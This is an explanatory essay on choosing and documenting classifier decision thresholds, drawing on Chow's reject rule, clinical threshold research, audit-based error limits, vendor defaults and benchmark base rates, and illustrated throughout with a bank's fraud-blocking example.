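In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to decide, and how its error rate depends on how often it refuses. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes: if a mistake has a cost of 1 and a refusal has a cost of c, the system should decide only when one of the classes has a probability above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it decides when the probability of the first class is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and refuses otherwise.

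Those limits are symmetrical because both kinds of mistake cost the same. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends the rule to unequal costs, as in the bank's case. It requires a mistake to cost more than a refusal, and a refusal to cost more than a correct answer. Researchers still treat Chow's rule as the optimum. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), for example, shows that a method that compares probability distributions can reproduce it.

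Chow's rule tolerates some error in the probabilities. With c = 0.2, estimates of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same action, so an error matters only if it moves the case across a threshold. Such errors do happen, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes separate thresholds for each class. The bank might do better with thresholds tuned to its model's errors than with 0.028 and 0.75, but it would have to tune them again for every new version of the model.

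In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer derived the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, credit them with probably the first derivation, in 1975, and note that Elkan found the same formula for machine learning in 2001. The formula is again C ÷ (C + L), where C is now the harm of treating a healthy patient and L is the benefit of treating a sick one. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a diagnostic test and obtained two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between, where the bank would use its reviewer.

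Medical tests make errors, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows how both thresholds depend on the test's accuracy. The same applies to the bank. Suppose its reviewer misses 10% of frauds and wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate payments. The average cost of a review is then

R + p × 0.10 × L + (1 − p) × 0.05 × C = 6 + 17p

At this cost, the lower threshold rises from 0.028 to 0.037, and the upper one falls from 0.75 to 0.38. The upper threshold falls so far because a missed fraud is expensive, and a reviewer who looks at many likely frauds will miss some. With this reviewer, blocking the payment automatically would be right even if its true probability of fraud were 0.60. The bank's threshold of 0.75 therefore depends on an assumption about its staff, which the bank should record along with the three costs.

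Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, objects that this calculation treats a test as a yes or no with a fixed error rate. Many tests return a value on a scale, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was to begin with. Ignoring this makes testing look less useful than it is. A bank's reviewer can adjust in the same way, by asking for stronger proof before releasing a payment that scored 0.70 than one that scored 0.05. If the reviewer does this, the band from 0.037 to 0.38 is too narrow.

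### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin proposed *decision curve analysis* in 2006 to compare medical prediction models. It measures a model's *net benefit* at a given threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

N is the number of cases. The last factor expresses false positives in units of true positives. A doctor who orders a biopsy when the probability of cancer is 10% accepts nine needless biopsies for every cancer found, so each needless biopsy counts as a ninth of a true positive. Analysts plot the net benefit over a range of thresholds, along with the net benefit of acting on everybody and of acting on nobody.

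At the bank's upper threshold of 0.75, the factor is 3. Using the raw scores, the bank automatically blocks 200 of the 1,000 payments in the calibration table, of which 155 are fraudulent and 45 legitimate. The net benefit is 0.155 − 0.045 × 3 = 0.020. After recalibration, only the 100 payments that scored 0.90 remain above the threshold. Of these, 95 are fraudulent, and the net benefit rises to 0.095 − 0.005 × 3 = 0.080. Automatic blocking costs the bank 100 less than reviewing the same payments if it uses the raw scores, and 400 less if it uses the recalibrated scores.

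A decision curve shows which model works better at a threshold of 0.75, but the analyst has to supply that threshold. The method is more helpful for working backwards from a threshold to the ratio of costs it implies. A bank without reviewers that blocks payments at 0.75 is treating a wrongful block as three times as bad as a missed fraud, which few banks would defend. A satellite operator that moves at a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 is treating a collision as about 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary manoeuvre. For SpaceX's threshold of 3 in 10 million, the ratio is about 3.3 million. These ratios hold only if the computed probabilities are right.

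### A cap set by reviewer capacity

Many fraud teams start from the number of cases their staff can handle. If the bank's reviewers can look at 1,000 payments a day, the simplest rule is to send them the 1,000 highest-scoring payments below the blocking threshold. The lowest score they review might be 0.03 on a quiet day and 0.20 during a large attack. During the attack, the bank would allow a payment with a 10% chance of fraud, at an average cost of 18, because its reviewers were busy with higher-scoring payments.

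This rule takes no account of costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a better version by Pietraszek, called bounded abstention, which minimises cost while keeping the share of refusals below a set value. The bank would rank payments by how much a review would save over the cheaper of the other two options. The saving is highest at a probability of 0.10, where a review costing 5 replaces an expected loss of 18. It shrinks in both directions, so the bank would fill the queue from 0.10 outwards.

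A shortage of reviewers then has the same effect as a higher price per review. If reviewers can only handle the payments from 0.056 to 0.50, the bank is acting as if each review cost 10. It will block a payment at 0.60 that it would have reviewed with more staff. If the record omits the capacity limit, someone who later recalculates the recorded threshold of 0.50 from the official cost of 5 will get 0.75 and suspect a mistake.

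One advantage of a capacity cap is that it needs only the order of the scores. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) compares two models on one dataset. Model A ranks cases better, but its scores are worse as probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.33 against 0.24 for model B. The table gives each model's expected loss, averaged over a range of relative error costs, for three ways of setting the threshold.

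| How the threshold is set | Loss, model A | Loss, model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the score that the costs call for | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the costs determine the share of cases flagged | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model A gives the lowest loss in the table, but only when the threshold depends on rank. With a threshold on its raw scores, it does worse than model B. A bank whose model ranks cases well but is poorly calibrated could therefore get better results from a rule that selects a set share of cases than from the cost formulas, at least until it recalibrates the model.

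### A limit on the error rate, backed by a guarantee

A bank can also start with the error rate it will tolerate. It might decide that at most 2% of automatically approved payments may be fraudulent, and look for the most permissive threshold that meets this limit. However, the bank sees its error rate only in samples, and it learns the outcomes late. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes a procedure for this situation, freshness-constrained audit capacity (FCAC), which uses fresh audit results to determine whether an action may be automated.

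The bank first fixes its error limits, a list of candidate thresholds and the share of payments to audit. It then picks payments for audit at random, including ones the system approves by itself, and waits for the outcomes. For each candidate threshold, FCAC counts the audits and errors among the payments that threshold would automate, and calculates an upper bound on their true error rate. It adds an allowance for changes since the audits, which is the average age of the evidence multiplied by the fastest rise in risk that the bank considers possible. If the total is within the limit, the candidate passes. FCAC uses the highest approval threshold and the lowest blocking threshold that pass, and a person decides everything else. If no threshold passes for an action, FCAC switches off its automation.

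Deng gives a sample record for one period of a public dataset of online payments.

| Entry | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Permitted action | approve at scores up to 0.0373; no automatic blocking |
| Evidence | 6,643 audits with 85 errors, on average 15.21 days old |
| Upper bound on the error rate | 1.906%, against a limit of 2% |
| Allowance for change | 0 |
| Actions | 2,777 payments approved, 490 sent to review, none blocked |
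| Total reviews | 798, including 308 audits of approved payments |
| Found later | 41 errors among the 2,777 approvals (1.48%) |

The audits found errors in 1.28% of cases. The upper bound is higher because a sample can have a low error rate by luck, and this is more likely to happen for at least one threshold the more thresholds FCAC tries. FCAC therefore divides the total chance it allows of a wrong permission among all candidate thresholds, both actions, and all future periods. If that total is 5%, this candidate's share is about 1 in 2,600, which reproduces the upper bound of 1.906%.

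The margin below the limit is 0.094 percentage points, and the allowance for change is zero. The evidence was 15 days old on average, so this threshold would have failed if Deng had assumed that the error rate could rise by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day. A reader can work this out only because the record includes the age of the evidence.

An assumption about change is unavoidable because, as Deng proves, past audits and current scores can't guarantee today's error rate by themselves. The same evidence is compatible with every payment approved today being fraudulent and with none being fraudulent. If the bank's assumption about change holds, the audits are random and nobody picks the evidence after seeing the errors, the chance that FCAC ever permits an action above its error limit stays within the chosen total. In a simulated stress test with rising risk, wrong permissions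 occurred in up to 99.96% of cases when the test assumed no change, up to 60.59% when it assumed half the true change, and up to 4.06% when it assumed the true change. Assuming one and a half times the true change almost eliminated wrong permissions, but it also cut FCAC's approval rate for safe actions from 29.5% to 1.2%.

Caution also reduces automation on ordinary data. With no allowance for change, FCAC automated 84.4% of the online payments on average. When Deng assumed that the error rate could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day (2.5% of its limit), the average fell to 5.4%. Deng tried to estimate a suitable daily rise from past audits, but there were too few of them, so the organisation has to choose it.

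Audits also take up reviewer time that automation is meant to save. On the same data, with a three-day delay before outcomes arrived, people had to look at 27.0% of payments when FCAC audited 5% of them, 23.2% when it audited 10%, and 37.6% when it audited 30%. The share was higher at 5% because most of the evidence was missing, and at 30% because the audits themselves filled the queue. Deng simulated the audits and the delays on public data, so a real fraud team may get different results.

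A limit on the error rate leaves out the cost of errors. Deng's 2% limit is an illustration and was not derived. The limit also applies to the average over all approved payments, whereas the cost formulas apply to each payment. Suppose the bank approves the 700 payments in its calibration table that score 0.01, of which 7 are fraudulent, and also approves 20 that each have a 30% chance of fraud. The average fraud rate is still about 1.8%, within the limit, even though each of the 20 costs 54 on average to allow and 5 to review.

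The limit also does not take amounts into account. In one of Deng's datasets, which covers two days of European card transactions, fraud's share of the money approved was about three times its share of the number of payments approved.

### One threshold for everyone

The bank counts every wrongful block as 20 in harm, but a traveller who can't pay for a hotel late at night may suffer much more. If C were 200 for that payment, the upper threshold would be 0.975, and with a score of 0.80 the payment should go to a reviewer. Dominitz and Manski calculated how much loss a single threshold can cause when the stakes differ between groups.

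They measure the cost as *regret*, the welfare lost compared with the best choice the decision-maker could have made knowing the true probabilities. Maximum regret is the largest such loss over all the probabilities considered possible. A rule with low maximum regret therefore does nearly as well as the best choice under any of those probabilities.

In the example, a planner chooses between monitoring patients and treating them aggressively. A monitored patient has a welfare of 1 if healthy and 0 if ill. Treatment removes the illness but has side effects, so treated patients have the same welfare, U, whether or not they were ill. The best rule is to treat when the probability of illness exceeds 1 − U. One specification has four groups of equal size, with U at 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. With a common threshold of 0.5, the worst losses are as follows.

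| Welfare if treated (U) | Best threshold | Worst loss with no data | Worst loss with correct probabilities and a common threshold of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The planner without data treats the two groups for whom treatment is mild and monitors the other two. In the first group, which is monitored, the worst case is that everyone is ill, and the loss is then only the 0.1 that treatment would have given them. The planner with correct probabilities applies a common threshold without considering how much treatment would hurt each patient. This planner therefore treats a patient in the first group whose probability of illness is just above 0.5. Treatment gives this patient 0.1, while monitoring would have given an expected welfare of almost 0.5.

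Dominitz and Manski report a maximum regret of 0.28 for the common threshold, rather than 0.30, because their computer search varied the probabilities in steps of 0.05 and narrowly missed the worst cases. With correct probabilities and a threshold fitted to each group, maximum regret is zero.

These are worst cases in an example whose groups differ sharply. When U is 0.5 for everyone, correct probabilities and a single threshold give a maximum regret of zero, compared with 0.50 with no data. The comparison also changes when the planner has to estimate the probabilities from ten patients per group. The common threshold then gives 0.18, slightly better than no data, and the fitted thresholds give 0.04. Noise in a small sample sometimes reduces the harm from a badly placed threshold by pushing some estimates to the correct side of it.

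Fitted thresholds also lose their advantage when the probabilities come from the wrong kind of model. In the four-group example, a standard linear model gave a maximum regret of 0.20 and a logistic model 0.23, even with unlimited data and the thresholds that would be best if the probabilities were correct. The planner would have done as well or better without any data. When Dominitz and Manski assumed that the risk never falls from one group to the next, maximum regret dropped to 0.08 for the linear model and 0.04 for the logistic model, because such models suit that pattern.

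A planner who must keep a single threshold can instead shift the predictions for each group by the difference between its best threshold and the common one. If the probabilities are correct, this also reduces the maximum regret to zero. A bank that did this could keep one threshold of 0.75 for all its customers, but its scores would no longer be probabilities of fraud. Its records would have to include the size of the shift, or a later reader would mistake an adjusted 0.58 for the model's actual estimate.

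### When the costs are in dispute

An obvious objection is that some of the costs and harms are unknown. The bank can look up refunds and wages, but it has to guess how many customers quietly stop using their cards after a wrongful block, and its accounts don't record the traveller's night without a hotel. Medicine has a similar problem. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that there is no consensus on the best way to determine a treatment threshold, despite several attempts, and that the threshold also depends on how much weight individual clinicians and patients give to the risks and benefits. One option is to ask them, and *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tests a method in which clinicians weigh the harms intuitively. Their answers give a usable number but don't determine whose judgement should count.

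The usual reply is that a range of costs still gives a range of thresholds. Suppose the bank's staff agree only that C is between 10 and 40 and L is between 90 and 360, with a review still costing 5. The upper threshold is then between 0.50 and 0.875, and the lower one is between 0.014 and 0.056. For any costs in these ranges, the bank should allow payments below 0.014, review those between 0.056 and 0.50, and block those above 0.875. The staff's disagreement about costs affects only payments between 0.014 and 0.056 and those between 0.50 and 0.875.

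For a single payment, managers only need to agree on whether a wrongful block costs less than R ÷ (1 − p), the limit below which blocking is right. At a probability of 0.80, the limit is 5 ÷ 0.20 = 25, so a manager who puts the cost at 10 and one who puts it at 22 should both agree to the block. If the true probability is 0.60, the limit is 12.50, and the manager who says 22 should want a review while the other should still block.

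This reply is weaker when the range is very wide. If the harm from a wrongful block could be rated anywhere from 10 to 1,000, the upper threshold could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.995, and the calculation would give little guidance on most automatic blocks. A police force that considers what a false match might do to an innocent person faces a range at least that wide. Dominitz and Manski suggest treating unknown welfare values like unknown probabilities, by estimating both and choosing the threshold that keeps maximum regret low. The planner still has to state which values are possible, and people who disagree about the harms may disagree about that too.

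## Why many thresholds have no stated justification

Pauker and Kassirer published their formula in 1975, and the bank needs only three costs and one line of arithmetic to apply its version. Yet Dominitz and Manski, who reviewed how researchers and practitioners choose thresholds, found that practice has generally not followed the formula. Their review helps explain how a threshold can come into use without a reason, but we can't use it to estimate what share of thresholds lacks one, because they argue from examples and don't count cases.

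### Conventions and software defaults

The most common convention is 0.5. Dominitz and Manski quote Esposito and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that a case with a probability of at least 0.5 typically counts as positive. A programmer who asks a model for a yes-or-no answer instead of a probability usually gets this threshold automatically, so the number often doesn't appear in the code for a later reader to question.

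Dominitz and Manski argue that a threshold of 0.5 is justified only if both kinds of mistake have equal costs and the model is of a kind that can produce the true probabilities. The bank's costs are not equal.

Rebalancing the training data makes 0.5 even harder to interpret. Because fraud is rare, a model trained on ordinary payments gives few of them a high score, so many researchers change the mix, for example by leaving out most of the legitimate payments. Suppose fraud makes up 1% of the bank's payments but half of its model's training data. A payment with no evidence either way will then score 0.5, although its real probability of fraud is 1%. A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 in the balanced data, but only 4 to 99 in real traffic, or about 4%.

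Dominitz and Manski found no explanation of why imbalance is a problem. They point to Elkan's 2001 advice to train on the data as they are and then calculate the best decision from the probabilities and the costs. They also cite a 2022 paper by Van den Goorbergh and colleagues, who warn that correcting for imbalance can make a model worse.

When one mistake is clearly worse than the other, people often move the threshold away from 0.5 without recording how they chose the new number. American guidelines on breast cancer use a calculator from the National Cancer Institute that estimates a healthy woman's chance of developing the disease within five years. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of cancer centres, recommends yearly surveillance below 0.017 and some form of preventive treatment above it. By the cost formula, this threshold implies that not treating a woman who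 will develop cancer is about 58 times as bad as treating one who won't.

Dominitz and Manski found no explanation of that ratio in the documentation, though it may be sensible. They also think it odd that the threshold is the same for every woman, since age and other illnesses may change the harm from a wrong decision. Recommendations on colorectal cancer screening, by contrast, imply a higher threshold for ages 76 to 85 than for ages 50 to 75, and rule out screening above 85. The stated reasons are that bowel growths usually take a long time to become cancerous, that very old people may die of something else first, and that they suffer more complications.

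### Vendor defaults in uses they were not set for

A company that sells a model usually has to set or suggest a threshold before it knows how customers will use the model. Amazon's Rekognition, a service that compares faces in photographs, returns matches with a similarity of 80% or more unless the customer chooses another value. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, used this default to compare photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 mugshots. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members.

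Amazon replied that 80% was suitable for uses such as finding celebrities or relatives in photo collections but far too low for police work, for which it recommended 99%. It added that its own larger test at 99% had produced no false matches. That result doesn't fully justify 99%, because a high enough threshold removes all matches, including the correct ones. The advice also didn't reach every user. In January 2019 Gizmodo reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition, neither set nor used a threshold.

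The 80% is the software's score for how similar two faces are, but it is also easy to mistake for a sign that one match in five is wrong. The ACLU's test involved about 13.4 million comparisons, so the 28 false matches were roughly two in a million, but they affected 5% of the people in the search. With a larger collection of mugshots, the same threshold would probably have produced more false matches.

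Suggested thresholds for newer products raise similar problems. The company TypeSafe AI released its model Jev in early access in September 2026. Jev answers fixed questions with a choice, a score or the probability that a statement is true, and doesn't write text. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe trains Jev with the aim of producing calibrated probabilities, and developers can test it on their own data to set thresholds for human review. PromptQL, whose software can help teams review Jev's results, reports that TypeSafe suggests starting with automatic action above 0.9 and human review below 0.5.

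These numbers can't reflect each customer's costs. For the bank, a blocking threshold of 0.9 would be right if a wrongful block cost 50 instead of 20. The suggestion, as PromptQL reports it, also doesn't specify what happens between 0.5 and 0.9. PromptQL itself advises sending cases in the middle to a person.

The lower number, 0.5, is especially hard to apply to a yes-or-no question. If the bank compares it with the probability of fraud, almost every payment goes to a reviewer, because almost every payment has a fraud probability below 0.5. If the bank compares it with the probability of the likelier answer, no payment goes to a reviewer, because that probability is always at least 0.5. The rule works better for questions with several options. For those, Jev also returns a confidence value that summarises how concentrated the probabilities are, and the thresholds may be meant for that value.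 A developer who copies 0.9 and 0.5 into a program has to find out which value to compare them with.

Some vendors recommend higher thresholds when the stakes are higher. Nyckel's *Tuning Confidence Thresholds* suggests accepting a model's answer automatically at a confidence of 0.95 for fraud and medical triage, 0.90 for content moderation, 0.85 for sorting support tickets and 0.60 for choosing which social-media posts to show. The stakes explain the order of these numbers, but not why fraud gets 0.95 rather than 0.97. The advice also uses one number for both kinds of mistake. If the bank followed it, a payment with a 5% chance of fraud would go through automatically, because the model would be 95% confident that it was legitimate, even though allowing the payment costs 9 on average and reviewing it costs 5.

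Rossum, whose software extracts data from documents, explains that it set its default threshold of 0.975 high enough that customers get very little automation, if any, until they change it. Such a default is fairly safe in an unfamiliar use, because the main risk is unnecessary manual work. Customers will probably lower it to get some automation, and then they need a reason for the lower number.

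Finding the right threshold takes effort. Contract.fit's *The thresholds* calls it "quite cumbersome" to do this for each field of a document, because customers may care more about errors in the document as a whole. If a document has ten fields, each with a 2.5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 22%.

### Benchmarks unlike the field

Even a tested threshold can lack a justification for the setting where it is used. In *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection*, Gheyi, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) tested Jev and other models on the files that tell GitHub, a platform for software projects, which tasks to run automatically. The models had to find "smells", patterns that may cause trouble later, such as a task without a time limit. The benchmark paired files with possible smells, and the smell was present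 in exactly half of the 1,710 pairs.

With a threshold of 0.5, Jev found 72.51% of the smells (its *recall*) and raised a false alarm in 9.47% of the pairs without a smell (its *false-positive rate*). Of its alarms, 88.45% were right (its *precision*). Real projects may have far fewer smells per file checked. Gheyi and colleagues calculated what would happen if only one case in ten had a smell, while recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same.

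| | Benchmark, half of cases positive | 1,000 cases, one in ten positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive cases | 855 | 100 |
| Negative cases | 855 | 900 |
| Correct alarms | 620 | 100 × 0.7251 = 72.5 |
| False alarms | 81 | 900 × 0.0947 = 85.2 |
| Precision | 620 ÷ 701 = 88.45% | 72.5 ÷ 157.7 = 46% |

The model and the threshold are the same in both columns. Precision falls because there are nine negative cases for every positive one, and each negative case is a chance for a false alarm. If only one case in a hundred were positive, precision would be about 7%.

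The error rates can also change. Gheyi and colleagues also tried Jev on 46 files from an earlier study, in which 31.5% of the pairs were positive. At the benchmark's error rates, precision would have been 77.9%. It was 71.7%, mainly because the false-positive rate had risen to 14.86%. A bank that takes a threshold from a public benchmark therefore has to measure both the share of fraud and the model's error rates on its own payments.

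Tuning the threshold on the benchmark doesn't solve this problem. Gheyi and colleagues looked for the threshold with the best *F1*, which combines precision and recall in one figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They chose each threshold on four fifths of the software projects and tested it on the remaining fifth. For Jev, the best thresholds were between 0.23 and 0.26, and they raised F1 from 79.7% to 85.4%. Someone could accurately present 0.25 as the result of careful testing, but F1 does not measure how serious a missed smell or a false alarm is, and the threshold that maximises F1 depends on the share of positive cases in the benchmark.

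Abnormal AI's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* explains that the email-security company removes any email it judges to be an attack from the inbox, so a false positive is a legitimate and often important message that the customer never sees. The company therefore compares models by how many attacks they catch at 99% precision. The harm from false positives supports a strict limit, but it doesn't explain why the limit is 99% rather than 98% or 99.9%.

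The 99% also applies only to the 1,985 test emails, which were all synthetic and modelled on difficult cases. If attacks made up half the emails in a test but only one in a hundred in a real inbox, a precision of 99% would fall to 50% with the same error rates. The real figure would probably be higher, because most legitimate emails are easier to recognise than the ones in such a test.

Data from the right place can still be too scarce. *Setting custom confidence score thresholds*, a guide for users of document-processing software, recommends reviewing at least 30 data points. Even if all 30 are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the error rate is below 1%, the user needs about 300 cases with no errors.

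### Workload and operational pressure

British police forces look for suspects by using software to compare an image, for example from a security camera, with custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Guardian and the newsroom Liberty Investigates saw internal documents about the threshold for these searches, and the Guardian reported on them in December 2025. According to the report, police leaders learned in September 2024 that a National Physical Laboratory test had found the software more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, black people and people aged 40 or under.

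The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) responded by raising the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the change the following month.

The NPCC told the Guardian it had not taken this decision lightly and had made it to protect the public. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, said it took the findings seriously. It had bought a new algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests, and planned to try it in early 2026. Neither body would say which threshold was in use.

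Both decisions had a reason, but the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show which threshold was better. The percentages include every possible match, right or wrong, so wrong matches raise them too. To compare the two thresholds, the NPCC would need to know how many of the lost matches were correct and how many innocent people appear in the results at the lower threshold. It would also have to decide how many innocent people in the results it would accept for each additional correct match.

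Pressure from a backlog can have the same effect in less dramatic settings. *Tuning thresholds*, a guide to systems with human reviewers, calls setting the threshold by the size of the queue a common mistake. It recommends first checking whether higher scores still go with higher accuracy, whether reviewers spend too long on each item, and whether the right items are reaching them. If these checks find no problems, the team can change the threshold and accept more errors in automated decisions.

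Raising the threshold in that guide shortens the queue, but raising the bank's blocking threshold of 0.75 would lengthen the bank's queue, because more payments would go to a reviewer. A note that somebody "raised the threshold because of workload" is therefore ambiguous unless it also describes what happens above and below the threshold.

Limited staff can be a sound reason for a threshold, as with the bank's reviewers in the previous section, provided that the bank records it. Otherwise, people can later mistake a cut-off chosen to limit volume for a judgement about quality. According to AI Engineer, the hiring marketplace Jack & Jill uses Jev to score 6,000 candidates for each job and passes the best 2,000 to a second model. In a test on 150 jobs, Jev's shortlists included 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet. Shortlists from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite included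 93.9%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Because the test compared models rather than cut-offs, it supports using Jev, the cheaper model, but does not establish whether losing about one wanted candidate in twenty is acceptable.

### Divided ownership

At the bank, the data scientists are responsible for the score of 0.80, and the compliance staff for the rule that blocks payments above 0.75. The threshold also depends on the figure of 20 for a wrongful block, which is partly a judgement about how much a customer's trouble matters. Neither group is responsible for that judgement, and each may assume the other has made it.

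When a company buys a model from a vendor, either one could set the threshold. PromptQL lists thresholds, review queues, logs and the approval of changes among the things TypeSafe leaves to the companies that use Jev. This is reasonable, because TypeSafe doesn't know their costs. But if a company takes TypeSafe's suggested numbers as expert advice, when TypeSafe offered them as a starting point, neither has taken responsibility for the threshold.

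The consultancy Bestpracticify proposes making the machine-learning team responsible for the model's accuracy and the chief financial officer responsible for what happens when the model is uncertain. This is better than assigning the second task to nobody, because the chief financial officer has authority over costs. But the two tasks can't be done separately. When the bank recalibrated its scores, a score of 0.80 became 0.60, and the right action changed from blocking to review even though no costs had changed. A chief financial officer who approved the threshold without seeing the calibration table would have approved blocking cases that should have been reviewed.

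Research often has the same division. Dominitz and Manski describe a common practice in which researchers first choose the method that predicts best by some general measure and think about thresholds afterwards. One popular measure, the area under the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, lets them skip the second step. The curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of frauds caught and the share of legitimate payments wrongly flagged. The area under it (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. A team can publish a high AUC without choosing a threshold or saying what a mistake costs.

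Dominitz and Manski object that the curve gives the chance of a high score if the payment is fraudulent, but the bank already knows the score and needs the chance of fraud. The curve can help to find a good threshold once somebody supplies the share of payments that are fraudulent and the costs. The area under the curve can't help to choose a threshold, because it averages over all of them.

Gheyi and colleagues found an extreme example of the gap between a good score and a useful threshold. One smell concerns files that can upload data from copies of a project that other people own. GPT Decisions, OpenAI's rival to Jev, separated cases with this smell from those without it almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. But at a threshold of 0.5, it found none of the cases with the smell because all their scores were below 0.5, so people who used the alarms could rightly call the score useless despite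 its high AUC.

Ownership of a threshold can also lapse. Fini, which sells customer-support software with adjustable thresholds, claims that in most deployments someone sets the threshold during installation and nobody changes it again. Fini has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible when the person who sets the threshold moves on to the next customer.

### When a conventional threshold is good enough

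A conventional threshold is simple, and often the exact number hardly matters. The payments in the bank's calibration table score 0.01, 0.40, 0.80 or 0.90, so any blocking threshold above 0.40 and up to 0.80, such as 0.5 or 0.75, blocks the same payments. After recalibration, the payments that scored 0.80 have a probability of 0.60. A threshold of 0.5 would then block 100 payments that should go to a reviewer, which would add 300 to the cost. TypeSafe's suggested 0.9 would block the same payments as 0.75. A conventional threshold is harmless when few cases fall between it and the threshold calculated from the costs, and the bank can check this by counting them.

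A shared threshold also makes results easier to compare, but only if the scores mean the same thing. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev's F1 on the benchmark was 9.0 percentage points higher than GPT Decisions'. When Gheyi and colleagues tuned the threshold for each model, the difference shrank to 3.75 points, so more than half of the apparent difference came from using the same threshold on scores with different scales. Comparability is a stronger reason for a shared threshold when several branches of the same bank use one model, or when all the models are well calibrated on the cases in question.

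Another advantage of a conventional threshold is that it is hard to adjust to get a wanted result. People who choose a rule after seeing the outcomes can usually find one that looks good. For example, Gheyi and colleagues combined an older, rule-based checker with Jev, and required Jev's agreement only for two kinds of smell, which they acknowledge choosing after seeing the correct answers. This raised F1 from 87.8% to 92%, and they warn that the gain still needs to be tested on new data. A threshold that someone else set beforehand would prevent this kind of choice. It protects less if the organisation also controls the score, because retraining the model can change the decisions as much as moving the threshold.

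A conventional threshold can do better than one tuned on the wrong data. Gheyi and colleagues applied each model's best overall threshold from their benchmark to the 46 files from the earlier study.

| Model | Threshold tuned on the benchmark | F1 with the tuned threshold | F1 with 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.26 | 73.0% | 76.4% |
| GPT Decisions | 0.06 | 73.3% | 74.7% |
| Tev1 4B, a small open model | 0.23 | 58.7% | 64.8% |

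All three models did worse with the tuned threshold. They found more smells, but false alarms increased even more. Separate thresholds for each kind of smell gave mixed results: GPT Decisions improved to 78.7%, Jev stayed about the same as at 0.5, and Tev1 fell to 61.2%. The set is small, and one person judged the correct answers, so these figures are a reason for caution about tuning, not proof that 0.5 is a good choice. Tuning can also help. In Dominitz and Manski's example with ten patients per group, fitted thresholds did much better than a common threshold of 0.5. The bank has less reason than most to keep an untuned threshold, because it can tune on its own payments.

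An organisation can use any of these defences and still admit that the number is a convention. Gheyi and colleagues chose two percentage points as the threshold for a negligible change in F1, and stated that this was a convention, not a tolerance derived for a particular use. If a bank adopts 0.9 because a vendor suggested it, the bank can record that in one sentence, along with the date and the name of the person who accepted it.

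## What the decision record contains and how it is kept

A note on where a threshold came from helps only if a reader can find it from the decision it affected. The bank therefore needs a decision record for each payment and one threshold rationale for all payments decided under the same thresholds.

### The record of the blocked payment

The bank could have written the record below instead of "payment blocked, 14:02". The *hash* is a short code that a standard procedure computes from a piece of data. Even a small change to the data gives a different code, so a reader can use the hash to check that the data hasn't changed since the hash was computed.

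| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision ID | D-48213 | Which complaints and later entries concern this payment? |
| Time | 20 January 2026, 14:02:07 UTC | When did the bank act? |
| Inputs | amount, merchant, country and card history, in an encrypted file, with the file's hash | What data did the model receive? |
| Model version | 4.1 | Which model computed the score? |
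| Raw score | 0.8000 | What number did the model produce? |
| Calibrated probability | none, because no mapping exists for model 4.1 | How likely was fraud, judging by past cases? |
| Uncertainty method and calibration date | one classifier probability, never calibrated | How did the bank estimate its uncertainty, and when did it last check the method? |
| Threshold | 0.75, applied to the raw score | What limit did the software use? |
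| Policy version | P-17 | Which rules and thresholds were in force? |
| Comparison | 0.80 is at least 0.75, so the blocking rule applied | Which rule applied, and did the software apply it correctly? |
| Action | payment blocked | What did the bank do? |
| Override | none at 14:02 | Did a person change the result? |

The record should hold both the policy version, P-17, and the threshold, 0.75, even though P-17 already contains the threshold. The policy version identifies the threshold the bank meant to use, and the stored value is the one the software used. If they differ, the investigator has found the fault. This works only if the software stores the value used in the comparison itself. If it copies 0.75 from a settings file while the comparison uses 0.70, the record will be wrong and nobody will notice.

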